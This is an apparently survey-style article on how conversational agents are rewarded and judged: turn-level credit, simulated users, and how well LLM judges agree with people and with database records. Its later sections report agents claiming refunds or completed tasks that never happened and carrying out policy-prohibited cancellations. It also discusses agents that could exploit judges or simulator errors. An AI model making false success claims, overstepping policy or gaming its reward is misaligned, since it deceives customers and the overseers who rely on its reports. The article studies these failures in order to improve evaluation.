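Deng and colleagues average ten samples per reading. Measuring a change as precisely as they measure a level would take twenty independent samples per reading. The problem is worse in practice, because one turn usually changes the patient's state only slightly and the noise can easily be larger than the change.

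The error in the total also depends on whether the program reuses its readings. If the reading after the third turn also serves as the reading before the fourth, its error is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Over seven turns, only the first and last errors remain in the total, with a variance of 2σ². If the judge makes a new reading each time, none of the errors cancel and the variance is 14σ².

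Consistent errors in the progress levels do less harm than consistent errors in the final verdict, which change the best policy. A judge that always gives the same wrong level to the same transcript still defines a potential, though a poor one. Training may be slower, but the best policy stays the same as long as the final reward is right.

In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the language model that plays the user to score each turn as well, so there are no separate readings. The model keeps two running scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship, and states how much each changes after every reply. The reward for the turn is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship score, divided by 100, so a 10-point improvement in both earns 0.1. The final scores give a separate outcome reward, and the researchers centre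 the turn rewards so that they redistribute credit among turns without changing the outcome reward.

Training raised Qwen3 8B's benchmark score from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means the user ended up no better or worse off than at the start. That comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't separate the effect of turn-level credit from the effect of training in general. The running scores are also only as reliable as the simulated user that reports them.

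### Dividing up the final score

Yu and colleagues assign credit after the conversation is over. GPT-4o first gives the finished SOTOPIA dialogue a goal score G from 0 to 10. It then rereads the whole dialogue and rates each utterance's contribution from 0 to 1, and the utterance earns the product:

rₜ = G · (contribution of utterance t)

In a dialogue that scored 9, an utterance rated 1 gets a reward of 9 and one rated 0.5 gets 4.5. In a dialogue that scored 2, the same utterances would get 2 and 1. The full method also rates how much each utterance did to maintain the relationship and seek knowledge, then rescales the three rewards and averages them.

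These labels require the whole dialogue, which doesn't exist yet when the agent chooses its next line. The researchers therefore train a reward model to predict the labels from the conversation so far. This model then scores single utterances during group-relative training. Because the training doesn't add up rewards over turns, the agent cannot get more reward by making the conversation longer.

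The next table compares ways of dividing the final score on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of 14 difficult scenarios. All the agents start from Qwen2.5 7B.

| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None, imitation of GPT-4o only | 6.76 |
| The full final score for every utterance | 5.61 |
| The full final score for one utterance, 0 for the others | 6.64 |
| Shares of the final score that add up to it | 6.74 |
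| Final score times a separate rating for each utterance | 7.21 |
| The same, plus relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Only the last two methods did better than imitation. Giving every utterance the full score was much worse, but this is a difficult form of learning from the outcome, because the reward model has to predict the result of a whole conversation from its opening lines. Dividing the final score among the utterances probably did poorly because an equally good utterance earns less in a longer conversation.

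Letting the labelling model see how the conversation ended seems to matter most. The trained agent scored 7.81 when GPT-4o labelled each utterance with that knowledge, but 6.69, slightly below imitation, when GPT-4o saw only the preceding dialogue. A finer scale didn't help in a separate test, where rating contributions on a ten-point scale gave 6.44, compared with 6.74 on a three-point scale. Different language models largely agreed on the labels, with correlations above 0.7, although they may also share the same mistakes.

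Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent was not exploiting its judge, because the gains held up with five different judges and five different conversation partners. Human ratings also improved, but by less than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored the full method 0.97 points higher than an earlier training method for SOTOPIA, while people scored it 0.48 points higher. Adding relationship and knowledge to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points but human scores by only 0.09.

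### Paying for the change in the goal score

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn for its progress toward the goal. The agent first writes a strategy for the turn and then a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores goal completion from 0 to 10 before and after the response. The program divides a gain by the distance from the earlier score to 10, and a loss by the distance from the earlier score to 0, so a rise from 8 to 9 counts as 1/2 and a rise from 2 to 3 as 1/8. It then maps the result onto a range from 0 to 1.

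With this scaling, the rewards no longer telescope. Going from 8 to 9 and back earns 1/2 − 1/9, or about 0.39, for no net progress. After the mapping, even a turn that changes nothing earns 0.5. The agent could again gain reward by stalling if it were trained on the total over a conversation, but it is trained one turn at a time, on groups of eight responses to the same conversation.

Grouping also removes much of the noise from the first score, because all eight responses share it. If all of them improve on that score, subtracting it and dividing by the same distance makes no difference once the program standardises the rewards within the group. The agent is then effectively rewarded for the level after its response, apart from a factor that discourages repetition.

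The second readings are still noisy. The researchers made eight trivial changes to the context of each dialogue in a set, such as adding a space or replacing a single word, and had the judge score every version. The variance of the scores reached 0.6, and in about a third of cases it was above 0.4. Standardising makes this noise a serious problem, because a group whose scores differ only by chance produces updates as large as a group with real differences.

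As a remedy, the researchers use the goal reward only if the variance among the eight scores exceeds 0.3. Otherwise, the reward is a rating of how well the response follows the strategy. Some pure noise still passes this threshold, but raising it reduced the final goal score, perhaps because it also excluded real differences.

On SOTOPIA-hard, with GPT-4o as both partner and final judge, imitation alone scored 7.11. Training both stages on goal completion alone raised this to 7.23, and the full method reached 7.65. Most of the gain therefore came from the other rewards. For one of them, the judge predicts how the conversation would go if the agent followed the strategy. In a separate test, removing this reward lowered the score from 7.63 to 7.20. Removing the goal reward lowered it to 7.21, and removing the rating for following the strategy lowered it to 7.50.

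### One score for the whole negotiation

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) use no turn-level scores in *Learning to Negotiate*. Two copies of Qwen3 14B with opposing aims, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, discuss a dilemma for up to seven rounds. GPT-4o mini checks after each round whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. If they have, one copy writes up the solution, and GPT-4o mini scores the text from 0 to 5 for how well it serves "Collective Agency", a broad ideal of expanding everyone's capacity to act. If the copies never agree, the score is 0.

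Only the final text receives a score, but training adjusts the model on the dialogue that led to it, because the researchers wanted to improve the negotiation itself and writing up an agreed solution is comparatively easy. Training is group-relative, with eight negotiations per prompt, and every word of a dialogue gets the same credit.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average negotiation shortened from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, rated the trained model's solutions above the original model's in 63.0% of the comparisons where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the two answers. A model trained for the same ideal without negotiation won only 41.8% of its comparisons against the original.

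A final score can therefore be enough, at least when negotiations are this short. It is easier to tell which turns produced the result in a dialogue of about two rounds than in an eight-turn counselling session. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not show which moves deserve credit, and they suggest turn-level signals as a next step. They did not test the parts of their method separately, and they warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

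### Whose idea of a good move?

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) train sellers only on the value of the final contract because, they argue, scoring each turn "bakes in the strategy prior the policy should learn". If a judge rewards every concession as progress towards a deal, a seller that holds firm for three rounds will earn nothing for those rounds, even if the buyer then pays the full price. The agent may learn the bargaining style the judge rewards and be less likely to discover a better one.

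With potential-based shaping, a badly chosen potential can slow learning but cannot make a worse strategy optimal. This guarantee doesn't cover the turn-level systems trained on SOTOPIA, because they train on single turns and neither of their rewards has the required form. Even with a bonus of the required form, a real training run stops long before it finds the best policy, so a misleading potential can still affect the trained agent.

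Yu and colleagues have a more practical answer because their ratings depend on how the conversation ended. A firm refusal can earn full credit if it led to a good deal. But the judge still has to identify which utterances led to the deal, and the extra rewards for relationship and knowledge are the kind of prior that the objection describes.

Other methods derive turn-level credit from outcomes, without a judge. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a method called ITPO does this for tutoring and recommendation without training a separate reward model, and it performs about as well as specially trained turn-level critics with much less computation. The survey also describes hybrid rewards, which use programmatic checks where they are reliable and a judge elsewhere, and which did better than either source alone.

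Tabacof and Joglekar concede that turn-level rewards might have changed their result for small models. The smallest gained nothing at their standard learning rate. A weak agent may need turn-level guidance to find any good strategy, but a strong agent has more to lose if the judge rewards the wrong bargaining moves.

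## The simulated user whose words the judge reads

During training, a language model usually plays the user in the conversation that the judge reads. If that model plays the user badly, the reward can be wrong even if the judge reads the conversation correctly.

Suppose the buyer in the television negotiation asks, "Would you take $200?" A simulated seller might answer, "Sure, $200 works for me!", while a person might answer, "No, someone's coming at six who'll pay $250." The judge correctly finds a deal in the first conversation and none in the second. The buyer earns a reward of (275 − 200) / (275 − 192) = 0.90 in the first, and so learns to ask bluntly for $200. A better judge or more samples would not help, because the transcript does contain a deal. A simulated patient who recovers as soon as the therapist suggests a walk distorts the reward in the same way, as does a simulated student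 who already knows Italian.

### Telling a model to forget Italian

Most simulated users are general-purpose models with a short role prompt. NRPA-GD, the planner that plays out whole conversations before choosing a move, takes these prompts from earlier planners in the PPDPP line. The seller is told to seek a high price, and the patient is given an emotion and a type of problem. The simulated user never sees the agent's strategy instruction, so it can react only to the conversation. For tutoring, Wang and colleagues note that language models translate very well, so they ask the student model to "temporarily forget" the translation.

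That instruction can change what the model writes, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of Italian. With the deeper of NRPA-GD's two searches, the simulated student translated every test sentence correctly, after 1.03 turns on average. PPDPP's student took 3.03 turns, and the crowdworkers in CIMA, who really knew no Italian, took 3.65 for the harder phrases. The search probably helps too, but it rehearses many openings with the student, which a tutor can't do with a real beginner.

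The differences between models are also suspicious. NRPA-GD has one model write both sides of the conversation. The tiny Qwen3 0.6B is unlikely to be a better teacher than GPT-4o mini, yet it finished its lessons in 1.08 turns, compared with 1.76 for GPT-4o mini. It may be worse at playing a student who doesn't know the answer, or the check on its translations may have been too lenient.

The simulated sellers were also agreeable. All 188 test negotiations ended in a deal, whereas pairs of people bargaining over the same kind of adverts reached one 91% of the time.

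### When the simulated user reports the outcome

Some designs rely on the simulated user to report the result. In NRPA-GD's emotional support task, a simulated conversation ends when the patient's action is "Solved" or the turns run out. As with TRIP's simulated donors, there is no independent check on the patient's report. Three people compared 50 conversations from each task, but only to choose between the shallow and the deep search. Their preferences can't show whether the patients' problems seemed solved, so no human check supports the 100% success rate.

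For the successor, UP-NRPA, Wang and colleagues created 300 simulated users per task. GPT-5 wrote their descriptions from personality traits and decision-making styles, and those in the bargaining and charity tasks also had strategies for resisting. Even so, with GPT-4o mini and the deeper search, every potential donor agreed to give. Buyers closed 97.9% of their negotiations, with an average sale-to-list ratio of 0.907 across all negotiations and about 0.93 across completed deals. At a ratio of 0.93, the television's buyer would pay $198, which is $6 above the buyer's private target and $27 less than the human seller got in the original conversation.

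*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the simulated user's mood as the reward. Its simulator comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) and gives each user a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how that person would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the user's next message. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

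The researchers call this reward "verifiable" because every change in the score follows from written reasoning. The reasoning makes the score easier to inspect but doesn't make it correct, because there is no known right answer for an imaginary person's mood as there is for a mathematics problem.

Training raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on the simulator's benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. In everyday chit-chat, which the training did not cover, the trained model scored 62.1 and Gemini 83.3, so part of the gain seems specific to the kind of conversation the model was trained on.

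The score also depends heavily on how demanding the simulated user is. When the researchers built a more demanding version, which accepted 33.1% of the agent's strategies instead of 52.4%, the same trained model's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained with the demanding user from the start scored only 44.7 on that harder test. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. A simulator that is more lifelike in this respect may therefore be worse for training.

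The evidence that the emotion score agrees with people's judgments is indirect. Wang and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about helping relationships and with ratings of empathy in single messages. This supports using the score to compare conversations, but the correlation could weaken once a model is trained to raise the score.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they asked people to rate an agent they had just talked to, then had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for how human it seemed and by 18% for overall quality. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete. If the same is true in emotional support, a simulated user's report of how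 a conversation felt deserves less trust than its report of what got done.

### Losing track of the goal

Simulated users also depart from their assigned goals. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who accepts a refund in store credit although the assigned goal rules it out. A judge that reads only the conversation would count the customer as satisfied.

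The researchers went through about 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, played the user, and sorted the failures by type:

| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Confusing or forgetting parts of the goal | 33% |
| Contradicting the instructions, such as inventing a credit card number | 23% |
| Ending too early or never ending | 21% |
| Running out of turns before finishing | 12% |
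| Getting stuck on one part of the goal | 11% |

Some of these errors help the agent and others hurt it. A simulated customer might invent a missing card number, which lets the agent make a booking. It might also ask to return two items when it was supposed to return one and exchange the other, and then even a competent agent fails the database check.

Larger models also failed to follow their goals fully when simulating users. Mehri and colleagues split each goal into parts, such as a task or a preference, and found that the simulators they tested failed on 10% to 40% of the parts. Showing the simulator an updated list of these parts before each reply improved its success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points, and further training increased the gain to as much as 14.1 points.

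Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, measured how often such errors accompany success. Code checks whether the final database state is right, and a judge, Qwen3 235B, checks the simulated user's behaviour against twelve criteria. They then calculate:

flawed share = successful dialogues with at least one simulator error / all successful dialogues

For the five existing simulation methods, this share ranged from 48.1% to 60.6%. In the worst setting, Qwen3 32B with a version of Mehri and colleagues' goal tracker, it reached 64.7%. ARGUS, which keeps the user's unfinished business in an explicit stack, lowered the average to 33.6%. The researchers call this share a false positive rate, but it is not comparable with the usual false positive rate.

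Some of the errors are minor, so they don't show that nearly two thirds of the successes in the worst setting were undeserved. In one dialogue, the user wants a train from Cambridge to Bishops Stortford and gets a list of ten. The script says to ask for departures after 05:28 and then take the earliest arrival, but the user immediately picks the right train from the list, as many real passengers would.

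Simulator errors were also common whether or not the agent succeeded. In the retail tasks, the existing simulators broke one of the user's constraints in 39% to 47% of all dialogues, so around half of a set of dialogues could contain errors even if errors had no effect on success. The judge also agreed less with human labels on broken constraints than on most other criteria.

The agents' success rates suggest that simulator errors can make tasks either harder or easier. With Qwen3 235B playing the user, switching from the standard simulator to ARGUS raised the same agent's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4% on retail tasks but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% on airline tasks. Errors that make tasks easier are a danger in training because an agent could learn to provoke them. Zheng and colleagues found simulated users that revealed information early or gave in whenever the agent struggled.

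### Users who digress, complain and break off

Even a simulated user that remembers its goal may be too easy to deal with. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built four kinds of difficult customer. One asks for services the agent can't provide, another digresses and complains if the agent ignores the digression, a third loses patience, and the fourth sends clipped or half-finished messages. Extra modules track what each customer has said, so that the agent eventually gets everything it needs. The table shows percentage success rates on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older dialogue dataset, averaged over four attempts.

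| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Digressing | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |

Digressions hurt performance the most, partly because agents lost track of the booking. Impatient customers made every agent apologise more, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed per task. The agents rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary widely. GPT-4.1 mini leads Qwen3 235B by 15 points with cooperative users and by 32 with digressing ones.

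The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B only on successful conversations with cooperative users. The model then succeeded with 91.6% of such users but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding conversations with difficult users to the training data raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first.

Telling a model to be difficult has less effect than using the full simulator. When the customer both digressed and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 87.6% of the time if a prompt alone produced the behaviour and 76.1% if the full simulator did. Nine human raters preferred the full simulator's conversations in about 70% of comparisons, though this doesn't show how often real customers behave that way.

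Newer agents cope better with some of these customers. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) reports that the impatient customer slightly raised the success of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K2.6 on airline tasks. The researchers therefore used 20 trial conversations to search for a difficult but valid user for each task. With these users, Gemini's success on retail tasks fell from 58.8% to 38.4%, and its chance of succeeding four times in a row fell from 32% to 10%. Kimi's success fell from 55.2% to 27.2%, which nearly erased its lead over GPT-5.4 nano. These results are close to worst cases, because the search looks for users who defeat the particular agent.

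### Real people with the same agent

To find out which simulated users are realistic, researchers have to compare them with people. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people.

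The simulators also wrote differently from people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. People also revealed details more gradually and were more accusatory when something went wrong. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In a small test, the researchers used their findings to write a more human-sounding persona for GPT-5 mini. Some features of its messages moved closer to people's, but the agent's success rates moved further from those with real people.

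In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A gap that large between two agents would look like real progress.

They also gave people 18 of these tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. They had set the levels by running every task five times with a simulated user. On the tasks the agent had always failed, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On those it had completed three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since a task with a true success rate of 31% would still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time.

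The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user represented the second group less accurately. A simulator that matches the average person could therefore still be wrong about many customers.

It is still unclear whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as people do, because both studies had people test only one agent. Shim and colleagues' five agents kept a stable order, which is mildly encouraging, but all the customers were simulated. An agent that relies on getting every detail at once could easily lose its lead when real customers leave details out. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller mix of easy and hard tasks to see whether the order holds.

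## How often judges agree with people and with recorded outcomes

A judge can misread a conversation even if the simulated user behaves like a real person. Researchers measure this by comparing the judge's verdicts either with labels from people who read the same transcripts or with a record of what happened, such as a database. Judges often agree well with human readers but poorly with records. Both comparisons use fixed transcripts, so they miss any new errors that appear once an agent trains against the judge.

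### Agreement with human readers

Deng and colleagues tested PPDPP's judge on 50 simulated dialogues per task. Against human labels, its F1 score was 93.7 for bargaining, 93.4 for emotional support and 94.6 for tutoring. With one sample per verdict instead of ten, the scores fell to 91.4, 88.2 and 90.3. Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B, the two open models that failed at Italian, also did well on bargaining and emotional support.

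These scores are high, but they come from a small number of dialogues. A judge that gets 47 of 50 dialogues right has an accuracy of 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 84% to 98%. Using ten samples instead of one gets roughly one to three more dialogues right per task.

The false positive rate is even less certain, because only failed dialogues count towards it. If 20 of the 50 dialogues were failures and the judge wrongly accepted one, its false positive rate would be 5%, with an interval from about 1% to 24%. Deng and colleagues report only F1, so readers can't tell whether the judge more often accepted failures or rejected successes.

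For SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues had several crowdworkers rate each of 200 episodes and compared their average scores with GPT-4's. Of the seven qualities they scored, goal completion had the highest correlation, at 0.71 when language models played the characters and 0.78 when people did. The correlation for financial benefit fell from 0.62 with models to 0.34 with people, so a judge that works on machine-written dialogue may do worse on human dialogue.

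A correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too generous. If GPT-4 added two points to every goal score, the correlation would stay the same, but a threshold of 7 would accept conversations that deserve a 5. When GPT-4 and the crowdworkers disagreed, GPT-4 tended to give the higher score. Some of the agreement probably also came from easy cases, since it is easier to tell a strong negotiator from an incoherent one than to rank two strong ones. The models' average goal scores ranged from 4.10 for MPT-30B to 7.62 for GPT-4.

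### Easy and difficult labels

Agreement also depends on what the judge has to find. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied pairs of language models that share a pool of resources. The two models talk, then submit their purchases separately. If their combined purchases exceed the pool, neither gets anything. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled what happened in each round, and the researchers compared these labels with human ones on 40 rounds from ten games. Opus had a specialised prompt and handled only three of the labels.

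| Label | Rounds with the label, according to people | Gemini's kappa | Opus's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | 5% | 0.79 | – |
| Appeal to fairness | 20% | 0.66 | – |
| Abandoning an agreement | 20% | 0.63 | – |
| Conflicting pictures of the situation | 40% | 0.53 | – |
| Dividing up the resources by type | 10% | 0.53 | – |
| Retreating from negotiation | 42.5% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Volunteering project details | 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
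| Recovering from a misunderstanding | 15% | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Threats and appeals to fairness are visible in the wording, but to recognise a recovery, the judge must establish that one agent corrected a misunderstanding and the other accepted the correction. People found recoveries in 15% of rounds, Opus in 40% and Gemini in 47.5%. Both models probably counted attempts at repair as successes too readily. Judging whether a patient's problem is solved is similarly difficult, because a patient may not accept good advice.

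This sample is also small, at 40 rounds, and the kappa of 0.79 for threats is based on only two rounds in which people found a threat. For the three labels that both judges handled, Yao and colleagues used Opus, which had the higher kappas. If they chose it because of these rounds, its kappas slightly overstate agreement with people.

Agreement can be much higher when the criteria are clear and the evidence is visible. In *EVIDENT* (2026), people and three judges used the same criteria to sort 126 runs of agents that operate on-screen interfaces into four outcomes. The judges matched the human labels in 88% to 92% of runs, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.87. They rarely disagreed with people about whether the task had succeeded, and most disagreements were about whether the agent had found proper evidence for its answer.

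### Testing a judge on its own tuning examples

Developers often revise a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with a set of human labels. Agreement on that set then overstates how well the judge will do on other dialogues. Fu and colleagues tuned the balloon game's moderator this way, so its 90% accuracy may be too high an estimate.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, measured agreement for a judge that rates the quality of computer code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the same score as people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched the reference score 51.9% of the time. If the full set includes the 15 tuning examples, and the judge gave those the same scores both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or about 41%.

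Tuning may not explain all of this gap. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model adjusted to their scores labelled the rest. The judge may therefore have disagreed with that model in cases where people would have agreed with the judge. The task is also not a dialogue, and exact agreement on a five-point scale is a strict test.

Wahi also tried to improve the judge by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of stricter definitions and extra checks never raised agreement above the initial 46.3%, and it fell as low as 42.6%. Asking for the explanation before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is a gain of only five directories, so it could partly be chance, but the change is easy to try.

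### Confident claims and database records

A customer-service agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies such false successes in 9,876 τ²-bench dialogues from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to the benchmark's programmatic checks, 8,146 dialogues succeeded and 1,730 failed.

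Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's closing message for two sets of text patterns: claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and admissions and handovers, such as "I'm unable to". The 616 failures that matched only the first set counted as false successes, and the 753 that matched only the second counted as honest failures. The other 361 matched both sets or neither. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

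Five judges then read a sample of 295 dialogues, split about evenly among false successes, honest failures and real successes. One of the five prompts showed the whole dialogue, and another left out the closing message. A third added a checklist, with questions such as whether the tool results showed errors. A fourth removed everything the agent had said but kept the customer's requests and the tool results. With the fifth, the judge had to go through the dialogue turn by turn. Three of the judges also read the whole dialogue with the benchmark's task specification, which lists the expected actions.

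The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogue | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.478 | 0.488 | 0.530 |
| No closing message | 0.640 | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.534 |
| Checklist | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
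| Tool results only | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.479 |
| Turn-by-turn instruction | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| Task specification | 0.632 | – | – | 0.529 | 0.528 |

No combination exceeded 0.65. Even with the task specification, which the agent never saw, Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.632. With about 100 dialogues of each kind, the standard error is around 0.04, so most of the differences between prompts could be due to chance.

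The judges seem to have trusted confident language. Advani converted their answers into a failure score from 0 to 1. Three of the judges gave dialogues with a confident closing message scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than dialogues with an admission of failure, regardless of the actual outcome.

Honest failures are therefore easier to detect, and the AUROC figures in the table exclude them. False successes made up 36% of all failures, so a judge would probably score above 0.65 if it had to tell all failures from successes. But false successes most need detecting, because neither the customer nor the company has any reason to check them.

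### A word-frequency classifier

Advani compared the judges with a much simpler program. It represents the closing message by how often each word and pair of words occurs, gives less weight to common ones, and learns from labelled examples which ones predict a false success. On tasks it had not seen in training, its AUROC was about 0.83. It took about a millisecond per dialogue, compared with four seconds for a judge.

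This comparison favours the classifier, which learned from labelled dialogues in the same benchmark, while the judges were given no examples. When the classifier was trained on airline dialogues and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. A version with a simpler learning method scored slightly higher, at 0.69, and 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised that to 0.83.

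The way Advani labelled the dialogues may also help the classifier and hurt the judges. Every false success has a confident closing message by definition, whereas the real successes include all kinds of closing messages. A classifier can learn this difference, but confident wording misleads a judge that trusts it. The labelling can't explain the whole gap, because the best judge reached only 0.640 even without the closing message. In a random split of the dialogues, the classifier scored 0.924 without the closing message, almost as high as the 0.934 it scored on that message alone.

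Advani also tested both methods as filters that select dialogues for human review. When each flagged 10% of dialogues, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and Sonnet 4.5 found 13%. About 50% of the classifier's flags were correct, compared with 58% of Sonnet's. These two percentages are not directly comparable, because the figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of Sonnet's. With the same error rates on the classifier's test set, only about 11% of Sonnet's flags would have been correct.

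A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids labels based on wording because its coding agents record in a database whether they think they succeeded, and tests check the real result. The best of three judges reached an AUROC of 0.54 in telling false successes from honest failures using only the agents' tool calls.

False successes made up 3% of failures in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in retail. This may be because the simulated customer can immediately check the phone when an agent claims to have restored a connection. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain that allowed such checks and had just 15 false successes. The tasks also differ in other ways.

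### A newer judge and human labels

Advani's judges are well behind current models. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran a similar comparison with 2,160 new airline and retail dialogues from τ²-bench and included a newer judge. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each conversation and its tool calls twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's record in only 56.2%. The published figures give these counts:

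| | Success on record | Failure on record |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 1,136 | 929 |
| Judge rejects | 17 | 78 |

The judge correctly labelled 98.5% of the successes but also labelled 92.3% of the failures as successes. Its kappa was about 0.07, barely better than chance. It made nearly the same errors every time, so averaging ten samples would have done little to correct them.

The benchmark's record can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the dialogues. They could see the company's policy, the transcript and the tool calls, but not the benchmark's score or the judge's verdict. When weighted to represent all 2,160 dialogues, their final labels matched the benchmark's record 81.8% of the time and the judge's verdict 58.4% of the time. A judge that accepted every dialogue would have matched their labels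 56.8% of the time.

The two annotators worked at the same organisation and initially agreed on 84.2% of these labels, so the human standard is also imperfect. But people who read the dialogues carefully agreed with the record far more often than with the judge. The material contained evidence of many failures that the judge missed.

Some of the worst failures involved actions that the company's policy prohibited. In one dialogue, a customer asks an airline to cancel a reservation that doesn't qualify for cancellation. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge accepts it. Human labelers confirmed 11 cases in which an agent changed the database when it should not have. The judge accepted all 11, even when its prompt included the full policy.

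GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, matched the human labels 73.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, when both read the complete transcripts. It still accepted 6 of the 11 prohibited changes and rejected 11 of the 55 dialogues that the annotators considered correct in every respect. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 prohibited changes but became far too strict, rejecting 40 of the 55 correct dialogues, and its agreement with the human labels fell to 58.0%.

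### Facts that a transcript does not contain

The two kinds of test can give different results because the evidence for success isn't always in the conversation:

| Goal | Where the deciding evidence is | What can mislead a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a price | In the words of both parties | A counter-offer that sounds like an acceptance |
| Translate a sentence | In the student's words | A correct answer copied from the tutor |
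| Feel better | In the person's mind | Polite thanks |
| Receive a refund | In the database | A confident claim that the refund is complete |
| Refuse an invalid request | In the company's policy and the database | A friendly conversation about a prohibited action |

When two people make a deal only in words, the transcript contains all the evidence a careful reader needs, so human labels are a good standard for the judge. But refunds are recorded in a database, and a human reader without access to it could agree with the judge that a refund was issued when it wasn't.

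Even in bargaining, the outcome can differ from the agreement. In Yao and colleagues' game, the judge found that an agent had broken a public commitment in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of rounds in which the agents asked for more than the pool contained. When the requests exceeded the pool, neither agent got anything, but a judge that read only the conversation could still correctly find an agreement.

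Showing the judge the final state can help. In *RUIBench* (2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, control robots and often claim to have completed tasks they failed. A fresh judge that saw only the last images the agents had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These percentages cover only false claims, so they don't measure how often the judge would reject a real success.

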